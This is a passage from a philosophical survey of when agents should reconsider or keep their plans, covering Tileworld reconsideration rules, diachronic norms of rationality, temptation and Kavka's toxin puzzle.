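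In Tileworld experiments, Schut and Wooldridge found that an agent that adjusted how often it reconsidered its plans outperformed agents with fixed policies. This supports letting the policy respond to circumstances. However, they assumed that the agent knew the probabilities governing how its environment changes and that these stayed the same, which they acknowledged was demanding. An agent in an unfamiliar world would have to learn the probabilities first, and would probably make its worst decisions about reconsidering while still learning.

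A later version, from 2004, compares distances instead of calculating values. The agent divides its average distance from all the squares on the board by the number of new holes it thinks have appeared since it last deliberated. It keeps its plan if the result is larger than its distance from the hole it is heading for. Suppose that hole is 4 steps away and the average distance is 12. If the agent estimates two new holes, it compares 4 with 6 and keeps its plan. If it estimates six, it compares 4 with 2 and reopens the question.

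The comparison is quick, but Cariani objects that it ignores how many points the holes are worth and how close the new ones actually are. It also makes an agent at the edge of the board more committed to its plan than one in the middle, because its average distance from other squares is greater. He also doubts that the comparison counts as reasoning about whether to reason, since the agent is only running a simple test on its surroundings. This objection has less force against the 2001 design, in which the agent does estimate the value of deliberating. But the more carefully an agent makes that estimate, the closer its effort comes to that of the deliberation it was trying to avoid.

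### Cariani's rule

Cariani finds a different fault in each of the other rules. The points rule is too closely tied to one version of Tileworld. Suppose an agent has 99 points, wants to reach 100 as soon as possible, and is heading for a 5-point hole when a 1-point hole appears right beside the agent. Filling the new hole would achieve the goal sooner, but an agent following the points rule ignores it because it is worth less. Time-based rules respond to time passing instead of to what has changed. An agent heading for a 7-point hole can safely ignore a new 2-point hole and should perhaps consider a 9-point one, regardless of how long ago it last deliberated.

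A natural repair is for the agent to reopen the question when the new option is sufficiently more desirable overall than the current one. This handles the agent with 99 points. The rule needs a threshold tied to a particular scale, since a gap of 20 units means nothing without one, but that is easy to supply. The more serious problem is that an agent normally finds out how desirable an option is overall by deliberating, so it would have to do most of the deliberation in order to decide whether to deliberate.

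Cariani's own proposal keeps the general form of that comparison but applies it to the separate factors that make an option desirable, which he calls *determinants*. In Tileworld these include a hole's points and its distance from the agent. Only *known* determinants count, meaning those that the agent can assess at little or no cost. An option o reopens the question if, for at least one known determinant dᵢ,

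dᵢ(o) − dᵢ(current intention) > τᵢ

Each determinant has its own threshold τᵢ. Higher scores are better, so a nearer hole scores higher for distance. The agent compares an option only with its current answer to the same question. For example, it compares a new hole with the hole it has chosen to fill. If the plan does not yet answer the question, the override ignores the option, and the agent deliberates about the question in the ordinary way when it comes up.

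In his worked example, an agent starts with two holes to choose from, one worth 2 points and 4 squares away, the other worth 5 points and 6 squares away. It chooses the 5-point hole. Then a hole worth 7 points appears, 2 more than the agent's current choice. If the threshold for points is 1, the agent reconsiders. If the threshold is 3, it carries on, unless the new hole beats the old one on some other determinant.

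Whether either result is good depends on things the comparison leaves out. Suppose the agent is now 5 steps from its goal and deliberates by comparing points per step, ignoring the tiles. Its current goal offers 5 / 5 = 1 point per step. If the new hole is 14 steps away, it offers only 7 / 14 = 0.5, so an agent with a threshold of 1 stops to deliberate and then keeps its plan. If the new hole is 6 steps away, it offers about 1.17, and an agent with a threshold of 3 misses a small improvement. That threshold may still be the right policy if the agent would lose more by deliberating than it would gain by switching.

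The points rule is a special case of Cariani's, with points as the only determinant. His rule also handles the agent with 99 points, because the designer can make reaching 100 a separate determinant. But if a designer can add a determinant whenever the rule gives the wrong answer, the rule predicts very little. Cariani's formal version even allows overall desirability to be the only determinant. This is harmless when the agent can easily assess overall desirability, but when it can't, the rule offers no general way to find easier factors to use in its place.

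Adding determinants also makes the agent less steady, since an option needs to pass the threshold on only one of them. If an agent tracks ten determinants, and an average new option has an independent 5% chance of passing the threshold on each, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The agent would have to raise its thresholds to keep its plans stable, and would then overlook more options that are moderately better in several ways. Suppose another publisher offers the translator a contract that pays slightly more for a slightly shorter book, with a slightly later deadline. Each difference may fall below its threshold, even though together they might give her good reason to switch.

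Cariani suggests that an agent could use a rough model of its own preferences for the check, which would take less effort, and keep the full version for deliberation. He takes the idea from work on explaining machine-learning systems, where a simpler program approximates what a more complex one responds to. But if the rough model left out something the agent cared about, the agent would never reopen a plan for that reason, and the check would not reveal the omission.

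The rule also needs an alternative to compare with the current intention. But if the theatregoer learns that the theatre has closed, she should reconsider even if no other entertainment has occurred to her. An agent built on Cariani's rule would therefore need a separate test for plans that have become impossible, which is easy to add. The 1988 paper lists procedures that its architecture still needs, including one for monitoring plans as beliefs change. Cariani has not tested his rule in simulations, and he says that comparing it with its rivals in Tileworld and elsewhere is urgent.

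The rule's thresholds are harder to set for someone like the translator. In week 5, she has already settled on translating 15 pages that week. A week off would be far better for rest, a dimension she can assess without effort, and the advantage will be just as large next Monday. A low threshold for rest would lead her to reopen her plan every week, but one high enough to prevent that might also keep her working when she was ill. Cariani mentions that thresholds could vary with an agent's circumstances, but the translator would then need an easy way to tell whether she was ill or only tired.

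## Is it irrational in itself to abandon a plan?

So far, the case for keeping a plan has rested on the benefits of steadiness to an agent, such as less deliberation and more help from people who rely on her. But people sometimes drop a plan when none of these benefits is at stake. Suppose that before she signed her contract, the translator was choosing between two novels and thought neither was better. On Monday she decided on the first. On Tuesday, having learned nothing new and told no one about her decision, she switched to the second.

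She is coherent on both days, since on each she intends to translate only one novel, believes she can, and ranks it no lower than the other. If she has made a mistake, she must have broken a *diachronic norm*, a requirement on how attitudes at different times fit together. Millgram reports that, in Bratman's view, an agent needs a special reason to give up a plan she has adopted, and the translator has none.

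### Can a decision create a reason?

The simplest explanation of her mistake would be that Monday's decision gave her a reason to translate the first novel, and that she ignored it on Tuesday. This faces the bootstrapping objection, raised earlier with the patient who decides to take a harmful drug. Suppose a man's reasons for lying to a friend have a weight of 4 and his reasons against it a weight of 5, so he shouldn't lie. If deciding to lie gave him another reason with a weight of 2, the total in favour would be 6, so he ought to lie. He would have made a bad act reasonable just by deciding on it. Broome, in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, finds this incredible, because an end may be "pointless, stupid or harmful" and adopting it doesn't change that. He says he learned the point from Bratman's 1987 book.

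Even if a decision creates only a very small reason, that reason would still determine the outcome in close cases, and it might not settle the translator's choice if her two novels are on a par.

The same difficulty arises if the decision triggers a norm instead of adding a reason. Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, considers the norm that someone who intended to do something earlier ought still to intend it now. That norm would apply even if she no longer saw adequate grounds for doing it. If it is restricted to cases where she still sees adequate grounds, the earlier intention adds nothing, because those grounds already make it rational for her to intend the act. The translator also has adequate grounds for the second novel.

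### Broome's requirement of persistence

Broome instead holds that rationality concerns only how an agent's attitudes fit together. Suppose a man intends to rob a bank and believes he will need a gun. On a *narrow-scope* reading of means-end coherence, he ought to intend to get a gun. On a *wide-scope* reading, he ought not to have this intention and belief while lacking an intention to get a gun. He can satisfy the wide-scope requirement by giving up the robbery, so it doesn't give him a reason to get a gun.

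It is harder to keep this flexibility over time, because nobody can change what they intended yesterday. Suppose the requirement were that if the translator intended something on Monday, she still intends it on Tuesday. By Tuesday, she could comply only by keeping the intention, and the bootstrapping problem would return. Broome's requirement, as Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, sets it out, gives her another way to comply. For an earlier time t₀ and a later time t₁, a rational agent satisfies this condition:

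if she intends at t₀ to do F, and no cancelling event occurs before t₁, then at t₁ she either intends to do F or reconsiders whether to do F

A cancelling event occurs when the agent reconsiders whether to F, comes to believe that she has done it, or comes to believe that she can't. The translator is irrational if she just forgets her plan to translate the first novel, but not if she reconsiders which novel to translate and picks the second, even though she has learned nothing new.

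It seems odd to treat forgetting a plan as worse than changing one's mind on a whim. In *Minimalism about Intention*, Tenenbaum imagines a driver who will pass 50 forks, each with two equally good branches. Making too many decisions at the wheel would tire him, so he makes all 50 before setting off, expecting to remember about 40. If forgetting an intention were irrational, and he had some reason to avoid irrationality, the ten or so he expects to forget would count against deciding in advance, and enough forgotten decisions could make it wrong to do so. But all that seems to matter is whether deciding in advance will make his drive easier.

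Altner argues that Broome's requirement is too weak. He adapts a case from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a French student under the German occupation must choose between joining the Free French and looking after an aged mother. Neither option is better, and they are not equally good. In Altner's version, the student, Paula, decides in the morning to join the resistance. By evening she regrets leaving her mother, reconsiders, and decides to stay. The next day she feels she is betraying her political ideals and returns to her first choice. She could continue like this until it is too late to do either, and she would still satisfy Broome's requirement because she reconsiders each time.

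Altner therefore proposes that an agent should reconsider if and only if she gets new information that would have changed her overall assessment when she first deliberated. If the health of Paula's mother got much worse, Paula should reconsider. Otherwise she should stick to her decision, and so should the translator. Of the positions discussed here, this is the hardest on an agent that changes course without explanation. It also gives Monday's deliberation authority over Tuesday's. A rival view is that the past can have no such authority.

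### Time-slice rationality

A time-slice is a person as they are at one moment. Hedden argues in *Time-slice rationality* that, for judging rationality, two time-slices of one person are related in much the same way as time-slices of two different people. In *Reasons without Humans*, a review of Hedden's book on the subject, Lenman identifies two claims. The first is that "All requirements of rationality are synchronic", meaning that they concern a single time. The second is that an agent should treat her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times as she treats her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

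On this view, the translator's switch is no more irrational than two translators choosing different novels. Monday's decision may still be evidence for her. If she remembers thinking harder on Monday, she has some reason to trust the result, as she might trust a careful colleague. But on Monday she found only that neither novel was better, which gives her no reason to prefer the first.

One of Hedden's arguments for the view comes from puzzles about personal identity. If a machine copied one person into two bodies, it would be unclear whether either copy was the original, and it would be strange if what a copy could rationally believe or intend depended on the answer. His other argument appeals to a moderate form of internalism, according to which an agent's rationality depends on her own perspective. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem...*,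 explains that advice to follow yesterday's plan is useless to someone who has forgotten it, just as advice to buy the winning lottery ticket is useless to someone who can't tell which ticket will win. She could follow the plan she now believes she made yesterday, but a norm requiring that would concern only her present attitudes.

Justin Snedegar argues in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) that a theory of rationality needs at least one diachronic norm, a requirement to fill in the details of partial plans. Suppose the translator intends to have the dialect words checked but never chooses anyone to do it. Each day she could safely leave the choice until tomorrow, so it is hard to find a day on which her attitudes conflict. But she still goes wrong if she keeps putting it off for weeks.

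Snedegar also considers how to explain this without a diachronic norm. If the agent knows that she must ask someone by a certain Friday, and that Friday comes and she does not intend to ask anyone, she is irrational by the ordinary standard of means-end coherence. When there is no definite last day, a defender of Hedden could say that she should intend, at every moment, to settle the matter in good time. But an agent could have that intention every day and never act on it, so Snedegar's argument still has some force. It does not show that the translator was irrational to switch novels, though, because a norm to fill in a plan applies only while the agent has the plan, and she has dropped hers.

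Abelard Podgorski objects that diachronic requirements govern reasoning, a process that takes time and that we judge as good or bad. For example, someone who keeps starting to compare two novels and breaks off halfway seems to reason badly, even if her attitudes fit together at every moment. Hedden finds Podgorski's own cases unconvincing but allows that there may be requirements on reasoning. He insists that they would be derivative, so that a pattern of reasoning is rational only insofar as it tends to help the agent satisfy the requirements that apply at single times. On that view, one unexplained change of course is a fault only if it belongs to a pattern that tends to leave the agent incoherent.

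Broome divides the two differently in *Synchronic requirements and diachronic permissions* (2015). He holds that reasoning brings people to satisfy requirements that apply at a single time, while the reasoning itself is regulated by diachronic *permissions*, which are rules about the steps an agent may take. Broome finds it puzzling that following these permissions should reliably lead her to satisfy the requirements. The permissions also don't solve Snedegar's problem, since an agent who is permitted to fill in her plan may still not do it.

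### Why a change of mind looks like a mistake

Some changes of mind look very foolish, which is surprising if there are no diachronic norms. Doody takes no side on whether such norms exist. He begins with someone who pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and another nickel to swap back. He then compares two game shows.

In one example, you know that box A contains a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. You put a $50 voucher in one box and then choose which box to take. You slightly prefer the beach, so you put the voucher in B. Then you start thinking about the slopes, come to prefer skiing, and take A, which doesn't have the voucher. Putting the voucher in B was reasonable as long as you thought the chance of switching was no more than one half. If you thought it was 30%, you gave yourself a 70% chance of getting the $50.

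In the other show, the prizes are a cruise and a stay on a ranch, and you prefer the ranch. A die roll decides which box holds the ranch, with a five-in-six chance of box B, so you put the voucher in B. You then learn that the ranch is in A, and you take A. In both shows, you would have preferred the same holiday with an extra $50, although each choice was sensible when you made it. Yet you seem irrational when you change your mind about skiing, but not when the die roll goes against you.

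A broken intention need not explain the skiing case, because you might only have predicted which holiday you would want. Doody instead appeals to a standing desire to tell flattering but plausible stories about ourselves. Because people are social, they want to seem steady and sure of their own minds. Taking the beach holiday could have hidden that you had lost a bet on your own preferences, whereas nothing you did on the ranch show could have hidden your bad luck.

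For Doody, someone who changes course without explanation may be acting against a desire she has *now*, which is an ordinary fault at a single time. How serious it is depends on her other desires. If you had come to like skiing far more than the beach, it could be worth looking fickle. An agent who didn't care how her life story sounded would make no mistake, though Doody warns against trusting our intuitions about such unusual agents. Doody seems right about why observers are suspicious of the translator, but the view is less convincing as a complete account of what could be wrong with switching, since a plausible excuse would remove both the fault and the embarrassment.

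In *The Subjective Authority of Intention*, O'Brien asks why an intention feels binding to the person who has it, not whether it is binding. She argues that in forming an intention, a person comes to see herself as open to criticism if she fails to carry it out. One of her characters intends to make a Christmas cake, learns in December that it needed to mature from November, and reproaches herself, while another makes the same mistake and feels nothing.

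This feeling is poor evidence for a norm, because people also have it about plans they think are bad. In another of O'Brien's examples, someone decides to go to the pub at lunchtime while judging that she shouldn't, and on the way thinks that she *must* stop for cash. The translator may feel on Tuesday that she has let herself down, but it doesn't follow that she has been irrational.

### Tenenbaum's minimalism

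Tenenbaum accepts that a person faces rational requirements because of what she is doing and what she judges she ought to do, but he denies that an intention for the future adds any of its own. His model of practical incoherence, adapted from Elizabeth Anscombe, is someone who repairs a water pipe with one hand while making holes in it with a pickaxe in the other. The translator is not incoherent in this way, because by Tuesday she is no longer pursuing the first novel.

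One objection is that deciding would be pointless if abandoning a plan were not irrational in itself. Suppose a driver decides to take the left branch at a fork, knowing both are equally good, and then turns right for no reason. It seems that either he had a reason to form the intention, and so has a reason to carry it out, or he had no reason to form it and was irrational to do so. Tenenbaum replies that this confuses sufficient reason with decisive reason. The driver had sufficient reason to choose left, so his decision was reasonable, but he had just as much reason to choose right. Deciding early was still useful because intentions normally persist, so he could expect not to have to think at the fork with impatient drivers behind him. That expectation doesn't require a norm against changing his mind.

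Waste makes the case harder for Tenenbaum. His character Larry can be a professional footballer or a stay-at-home father, and neither is better. He decides on football and spends $200 on a ball and net. The next day he tells Barcelona's manager that he is staying at home after all. Larry seems foolish, but staying at home would not have been the worse choice even if it had cost $200 more.

Tenenbaum then changes the story. Larry gets a phone call and thinks he hears that the team has dropped him, so he reasonably gives up his plan to play. A second call reveals that the first was from his cousin, who was talking about ear drops. Larry then decides to stay at home without thinking further. He looks just as foolish as in the original story, but he gave up the plan for a good reason and so broke no norm of persistence. Tenenbaum concludes that Larry must seem foolish for some other reason.

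He thinks that we imagine Larry continuing to change his mind, wasting another $200 each time until he is poor. That would be irrational, because Larry needs money for almost anything he might want, but it doesn't follow that a single change is irrational. Similarly, accepting every drink at a party would be a disaster, but that doesn't mean a guest should refuse each one. Larry may also have been incoherent from the start, if he was disposed to choose football over staying at home but to choose staying at home if staying cost him $200 more. That would be a fault in his attitudes at a single time.

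The same reasoning applies to Paula. She believes she ought to either fight or look after her mother, so if she keeps switching until she can do neither, she fails to do what she believes she ought to do. This can explain what is wrong with switching endlessly without implying that her first switch was a mistake.

Tenenbaum extends the argument to means. Suppose someone judges Paris and London equally good for a holiday and decides on Paris. If he may drop Paris without deliberating, then he may also fail to buy the tickets, as long as he goes to London instead. But minimalism is stricter about plans that are already under way. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, a summary of his later theory, Tenenbaum treats baking a cake as one long action with gaps, since the baker also does things in the meantime that are not means to the cake. In the same way, the translator is in the middle of translating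 a book by week 5. While she pursues that end, she needs to take sufficient means to it, even if she is asleep or at lunch for much of the week. But this requirement doesn't prevent her from giving up the end.

### Governing oneself over time

Bratman agrees that the general usefulness of planning is not enough to explain why an agent should keep a plan in a particular case. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), he looks for the missing explanation in self-governance. An agent governs herself at a given time when what she values and plans forms a coherent practical standpoint that guides what she does. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), he argues that to govern herself over time, she must do this at each moment and her decisions must also connect with one another. He uses the term "shuffling" for switches like that of Sartre's student, where each decision expresses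 something the student values but the second doesn't carry on from the first.

He first considers deriving the need for connection from what intentions do, which is to settle questions for later. But intentions may need to do this only while the agent judges that the reasons *strongly* favour the plan, and the student never judges that. He therefore turns to an analogy with people acting together.

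In his theory of shared agency, people who act together each intend the joint activity, and each intends it to come about partly through the other's intention. They adjust to each other and make their detailed plans fit. They correctly believe that each would give up the intention if the other did, and that they will succeed if both persist. All of this is common knowledge between them. Something similar can hold for one person at different times. Suppose a woman decides in the afternoon how she will answer certain questions at an evening interview, and prepares part of her answers. She expects to carry out the plan because she will still intend it that evening. That evening, she fills in the rest to fit what she prepared, and she knows that she has this intention because she formed it earlier.

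The analogy is imperfect, because the evening can't influence the afternoon. But Bratman points out that when generations of builders work on one cathedral, the later ones can't influence the earlier ones either. He concludes that someone who follows through on a plan, unlike someone who shuffles, is in a sense acting together with herself.

An agent might not care that shuffling disrupts its self-governance over time. Bratman therefore adds that self-governing planners have self-governance over time as an *end*, something they want for its own sake. In *Rational Planning Agency*, he argues that an agent capable of such self-governance is under rational pressure to have this end. On this view, an agent that changes course without explanation acts against something it wants, or should want.

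He calls the result "a modest plan conservatism", and it is modest in several ways. Other ends can outweigh this one. If the two options are on a par, it may also be too weak to make the earlier one better. And changing a plan's details can leave most of the agent's self-governance intact. A law student who moves from criminal law to tort law is still carrying out her plan to get a degree, and if she has good reason to move, staying with criminal law would just be stubborn.

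Tenenbaum objects that self-governance is only one end among many, so it can provide reasons to keep a plan but not a requirement to keep it. Tenenbaum and Bratman may disagree less than this suggests. Shemmer (2025), in *Synchronic Plan Rationality*, describes Bratman as trying to establish *pro tanto* reasons, which count in favour of something but can be outweighed by stronger reasons. Bratman adds that such a reason applies on each particular occasion, and doesn't just follow from the benefits of being a steady person.

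The bootstrapping objection also returns in a weaker form. Suppose the man whose reasons are 5 to 4 against lying has decided to lie, and cares a great deal about governing himself over time. That concern might give him enough extra reason to make lying the better-supported choice. Bratman can reply that the extra reason comes from an end the man already had, and that this end supports following through only if he would look back on the lie without regret.

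Ferrero thinks even this much conservatism is too much when the reasons don't settle what to do. He proposes that an agent with limited time to deliberate ought to keep an intention if she believes that she has remembered it correctly and that it is still justified. But he makes an exception for an agent who acquires a different intention that she thinks is equally well supported, so the translator may switch novels. This seems the better verdict for her, since her later choices hardly need to cohere with one day's decision that had no consequences. Bratman's argument has more force for Sartre's student, who is deciding what kind of life to lead and may well care whether the decision lasts until the next day.

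## Should a plan be carried out when something else now looks better?

When the translator switched novels, she thought the second was neither better nor worse than the first. An agent with a plan often faces a harder choice, because when the time comes she ranks something else above what she planned to do. A man who decided at breakfast to skip dessert may want it very much by evening. His ranking has changed even though he has learned nothing new, so it is unclear which ranking he should act on.

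Philosophers test their answers on two kinds of case. In temptation, an agent's ranking of her options changes temporarily, and it seems reasonable for her to stick to her plan. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, an agent would gain by planning to do something that he will have no reason to do when the time comes, and doing it seems absurd to many people. It is difficult to find a principle that supports both verdicts.

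### One drink, none or many

Suppose a woman is going to a party where she will first accept or refuse a drink and, if she accepts, later choose whether to stop or have more. She thinks having just one drink would make for the best evening, but she knows that after it she will want more for a few hours, and that the next morning she would regret having had more.

| Path | Result | Value to her before the party and the next morning | Value to her after the first drink |
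|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, then stop | One drink | 8 | 4 |
| Refuse | No drinks | 5 | 1 |
| Accept, then carry on | Many drinks | 2 | 7 |

A *naive* chooser picks the path that looks best now, without asking whether she will follow it to the end. She accepts the first drink, expecting to stop after it. Once she has drunk it, she values carrying on at 7 and stopping at 4, so she carries on and has an evening she ordinarily values at 2.

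A *sophisticated* chooser works backwards from the last choice. She predicts that she would keep drinking after one drink, so she values accepting the first drink at 2. Refusing is worth 5, so she refuses.

A *resolute* chooser gets 8 by accepting the drink with a plan to stop, and then stopping because that was her plan, even though by then she would rather carry on.

The sophisticated chooser could also have her one drink by arranging for a friend to take her home after it. This is worth doing if the trouble of arranging it outweighs less than 3 units of benefit, the difference between 8 and 5. A resolute chooser gets the same result without that trouble.

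But nobody becomes resolute just by planning to be. Let r be the probability that the woman would really stop. Accepting is then worth 8r + 2(1 − r), which is more than 5 only if r is more than one half. If she has managed to stop at only three of her last ten parties, she might put r at 0.3. Accepting is then worth 3.8, so she should refuse. If she wrongly thinks she is resolute, she does as badly as a naive chooser.

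The scores of 2, 5 and 8 also come from her ordinary ranking. By the ranking she has after the first drink, the resolute chooser gives up an option scored 7 for one scored 4. A defender of resoluteness has to explain why she should do that, not only why before the party she would want to be someone who does.

### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers a man a million dollars for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether he has the intention, and if he does, the money will be in his bank account by morning. He doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep it.

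He would happily be ill for a day to become a millionaire. But by the afternoon he will either have the money or not, and drinking can't affect that. He can't plan to form the intention and then change his mind, because someone who plans to change his mind doesn't intend to drink. He could give himself a reason to drink by arranging that, if he doesn't, a hitman will kill him or his fortune will go to a political party he dislikes. But the contract excludes such arrangements and hypnosis.

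Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly voluntary. They are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, much as beliefs rest on evidence. The man is offered a million dollars to intend to drink the toxin but has no reason to drink it, so he can't form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty.

*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* points out that "can't" could mean two things here. It could mean that no state of mind would count as an intention in these circumstances, or that the man could have the intention but couldn't form it rationally. Kavka's contract has to exclude hypnosis, which suggests the second meaning.

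A milder case makes even this less certain. In an example from Howard Sobel that Mintoff quotes, anyone who now intends to hand over a red pencil in five minutes gets a nickel now, whether or not they then do it. Mintoff thinks a rational agent could form this intention and get the nickel, even though handing over the pencil is a slight bother and, like drinking the toxin, earns nothing further. Perhaps people imagine that they would hand it over out of politeness, which would give them a reason to do it. Otherwise, the unpleasantness of the toxin, rather than the timing of the reward, may be what stops the man in Kavka's story.

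### The case for resolute choice

McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, complains that the standard theory of rational choice makes people settle for second best. He is writing about the rules of social institutions, which under that theory people can treat only as maxims, not as real constraints on their choices. In the party example, second best is the sophisticated chooser's 5.

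The woman at the party might still ask why she should stop now. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen answers that her later self has an incentive to keep her earlier self's resolve when resolute choice gives the best outcome. Both her rankings put one drink above none, by 8 to 5 before the first drink and by 4 to 1 after it. If she weren't resolute, she would have refused the first drink, which is worse on either ranking. But by the time she has to stop, she has already had that drink, whether or not she carries on. She is now choosing between stopping, which she values at 4, and carrying on, which she values at 7. The incentive gives her a good reason to be a resolute person, but it isn't obvious how it gives her a reason to stop.

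Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, tries to close this gap with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. The neighbour will help him if she expects help in return. But the farmer is about to retire to Florida and doesn't care about her, so once she has helped him, he will gain nothing by helping her. He is also a poor liar. If he thinks he will have no good reason to help her, he can't sincerely assure her that he will, and they each harvest alone.

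Gauthier thinks this farmer is wrong about his reasons. If the farmer aims to make his life go as well as possible, he should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the actions it makes possible. A farmer whose way of deliberating leads him to honour his assurances can give them, and ends up better off than one who harvests alone.

Gauthier doesn't think people should honour every assurance. Suppose a man promises to meet someone the next day no matter what, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. The next day, he should compare how his life will go if he keeps the promise with how it would have gone if he had made no commitment. Keeping it would leave him worse off, so the promise was foolish and, setting morality aside as Gauthier does, it is rational for him to break it. Now suppose he offers $100 for something worth $120 to him, and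 then realizes that the seller would have taken $50. He should still pay, because he is $20 better off than if he had made no offer. If he honoured only the best offers he could have made, a seller who knew this would have no reason to trust him.

This test also blocks the simplest kind of bootstrapping. The patient who decides to take a harmful drug gains nothing from deciding, so his decision does not make taking the drug rational.

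By the same test, the man in Kavka's story should drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than no commitment and no money. Since he can work this out in advance, he can form the intention to drink it. Gauthier argues that, for a million dollars, it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch with a tube in one's mouth that releases the toxin in the morning, so it must be better still to decide to drink it and sleep in comfort. An opponent can accept this and reply that it shows only that the intention would be useful to have. Unlike the man on the couch, a man who has merely decided to drink the toxin can still choose not to in the morning, when he already has the money.

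This opponent thinks each act should be judged only by what the agent can still bring about. On this view it can be rational to make oneself irrational. The farmer would do well to convince himself that he ought to return the neighbour's help, but the belief would be false. Gauthier accepts that this view is consistent, but objects that it makes rational deliberation defeat its own aim, even though there is an alternative that does not. He also rejects the comparison with useful false beliefs. Truth is a standard for beliefs that doesn't depend on how people reason, but he denies that there is a comparable standard for the rationality of particular acts.

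The opponent will answer that there is such a standard, namely whichever act makes the agent's life go best from now on. Mintoff reports that Sobel thinks it would take magic for an intention to make an act rational in the way Gauthier describes. The objection to Gauthier's view is easier to see if the toxin does more damage. Suppose it would permanently destroy the man's sense of smell, and that he would accept this for a million dollars. By Gauthier's test, he should drink it even after the money is in the bank, when he would lose his sense of smell and gain nothing more.

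Gauthier himself doesn't think the earlier decision always settles whether to carry out a plan. He once argued that if it was rational to make a threat, it was rational to carry it out when it failed. He came to think that this ignored what the agent has since learned, that the threat has left her worse off. Honouring an assurance can also leave an agent worse off if he is unlucky. Suppose returning the neighbour's help has an 80% chance of leaving the farmer with 8 and a 20% chance of leaving him with 0, while he gets 5 if neither helps the other. He expects 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 from the deal, more than the 5 he would get without it. But if he is unlucky, honouring the deal leaves him with less than that 5, so by the test he should not honour it. The neighbour gets 10 if they help each other, 9 if neither helps, and 0 if she alone helps. Because she can foresee that he won't return her help if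 he is unlucky, she expects only 0.8 × 10 = 8 from the deal and refuses it.

Gauthier's solution is to apply the test to policies. If the farmer makes ten such deals and luck goes as expected, he gets 64, against 50 for making none, so he is ahead even after honouring the two that went badly. A policy of making threats and carrying them out can leave an agent better off in the same way. But a rational agent could not sincerely make a threat if carrying it out would wipe out everything the policy had gained, even if the threat would almost certainly work. Gauthier admits that she may therefore miss out on something valuable.

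Gauthier's test is harder to apply at the party, because the result depends on what the woman would have done without a commitment. If she would have refused every drink, stopping at one is better on either of her rankings. If she would have drunk a lot, stopping is still better by her ordinary ranking, by 8 to 2, but by the ranking she has when she makes the choice, she would have been better off with no commitment, by 7 to 4. Gauthier is concerned with how well her life goes, and a few hours of wanting another drink hardly changes that, so he could insist on the ordinary ranking. But then her reason to resist comes mostly from the choice of ranking, and her commitment adds little to it.

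### The no-regret condition

In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), Bratman set out a view on which the woman should stop at one drink but the man should not drink the toxin. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, explains how Bratman analyses two alternatives, sophisticated and resolute planning. A sophisticated planner accepts that a rational agent does not plan to do something while expecting that, when the time comes and everything is as she foresaw, she won't do it. She also accepts that what it is rational to do depends on the agent's ranking at the time of action. Together these ideas rule out both planning to stop at one drink and planning to drink the toxin. A resolute planner keeps only the first idea, so she can make both plans and has to carry them out. Bratman objects that resolute planning neglects the fact that we are "temporally and causally located".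 By the afternoon, the man can affect only whether he gets ill.

Bratman's own example of temptation is Ann, who likes a beer with dinner and a good book afterwards. After two beers she can't concentrate on the book. Before dinner she prefers one beer and the book, but every evening, once she has had the first beer, she prefers a second. Bratman proposes that, other things being equal, she should stick to her plan if it meets the *no-regret condition*, which has two parts:

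- if she sticks to the plan, she will be glad she did
- if she abandons it, she will wish she had stuck to it

Ann's plan meets both parts. So does the plan to have one drink at the party, because by the next morning the woman again values one drink at 8 and many at 2. The plan to drink the toxin meets neither, because the man will be ill for no reason if he drinks it and will be well and no poorer if he doesn't.

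The condition also distinguishes temptation from an ordinary change of mind. If Ann had permanently lost interest in reading, she would not regret the second beer, and the condition would give her no reason to refuse it.

Alberts, who wrote as a student, argues that this view is no longer about intention. He reads Bratman as holding that an ideal agent would intend to drink the toxin, collect the money and then drop the plan. But such an agent would know from the start that he wasn't going to drink, and one can't intend to do what one knows one won't do. This is a good objection to the view Alberts describes, but *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, by Hinchman, reads Bratman as saying that the agent can't form the intention at all, because he expects that he would reasonably abandon it and not regret doing so. Hinchman's reading makes better sense of the condition, which then explains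 why people can plan to resist temptation but can't plan to drink the toxin. It also means that Bratman's agent never gets the million dollars. Gauthier thinks it "mad" not to be the sort of person who would drink, but a defender of Bratman can reply that the billionaire is rewarding a failure to respond to reasons.

There is another reason to doubt that the no-regret condition is about intention. Suppose a second woman comes to the party with no plan, has one drink and considers another. She will also be glad tomorrow if she stops. If that gives her a reason to stop, then the woman who made a plan has the same reason, and it is unclear what her plan adds. Bratman could answer that if the first woman keeps drinking, she will regret having abandoned her plan, whereas the second woman has no plan to abandon. But the next morning, most people regret the hangover rather than the abandoned plan.

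Hinchman instead asks why an agent should care now about a regret she will feel later. If the woman at the party cares how she will feel tomorrow, she has a present reason to stop drinking, as even a defender of time-slice rationality can accept. But if the drink has made her stop caring about tomorrow, it is hard to see why tomorrow's regret should give her a reason to stop. Bratman's later work suggests an answer. He argues that planners want to govern themselves over time, and this desire would give her a present reason to stop, though she might still want the next drink more.

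Hinchman also notes that nobody can expect never to regret an act, because any act may have unforeseen consequences. What matters is whether the agent will regret having been unreasonable, given what she expected at the time. In his own account, forming an intention is like telling one's later self a story in which that later self is a character. The agent expects to be "swept along" by the story when the time comes. This may well describe how some people keep to one drink in an evening. But a person can stop believing a story as easily as she can stop believing in a plan, and Hinchman says he has not fully explained why letting the story sweep her along would be rational.

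### Leaving the question closed

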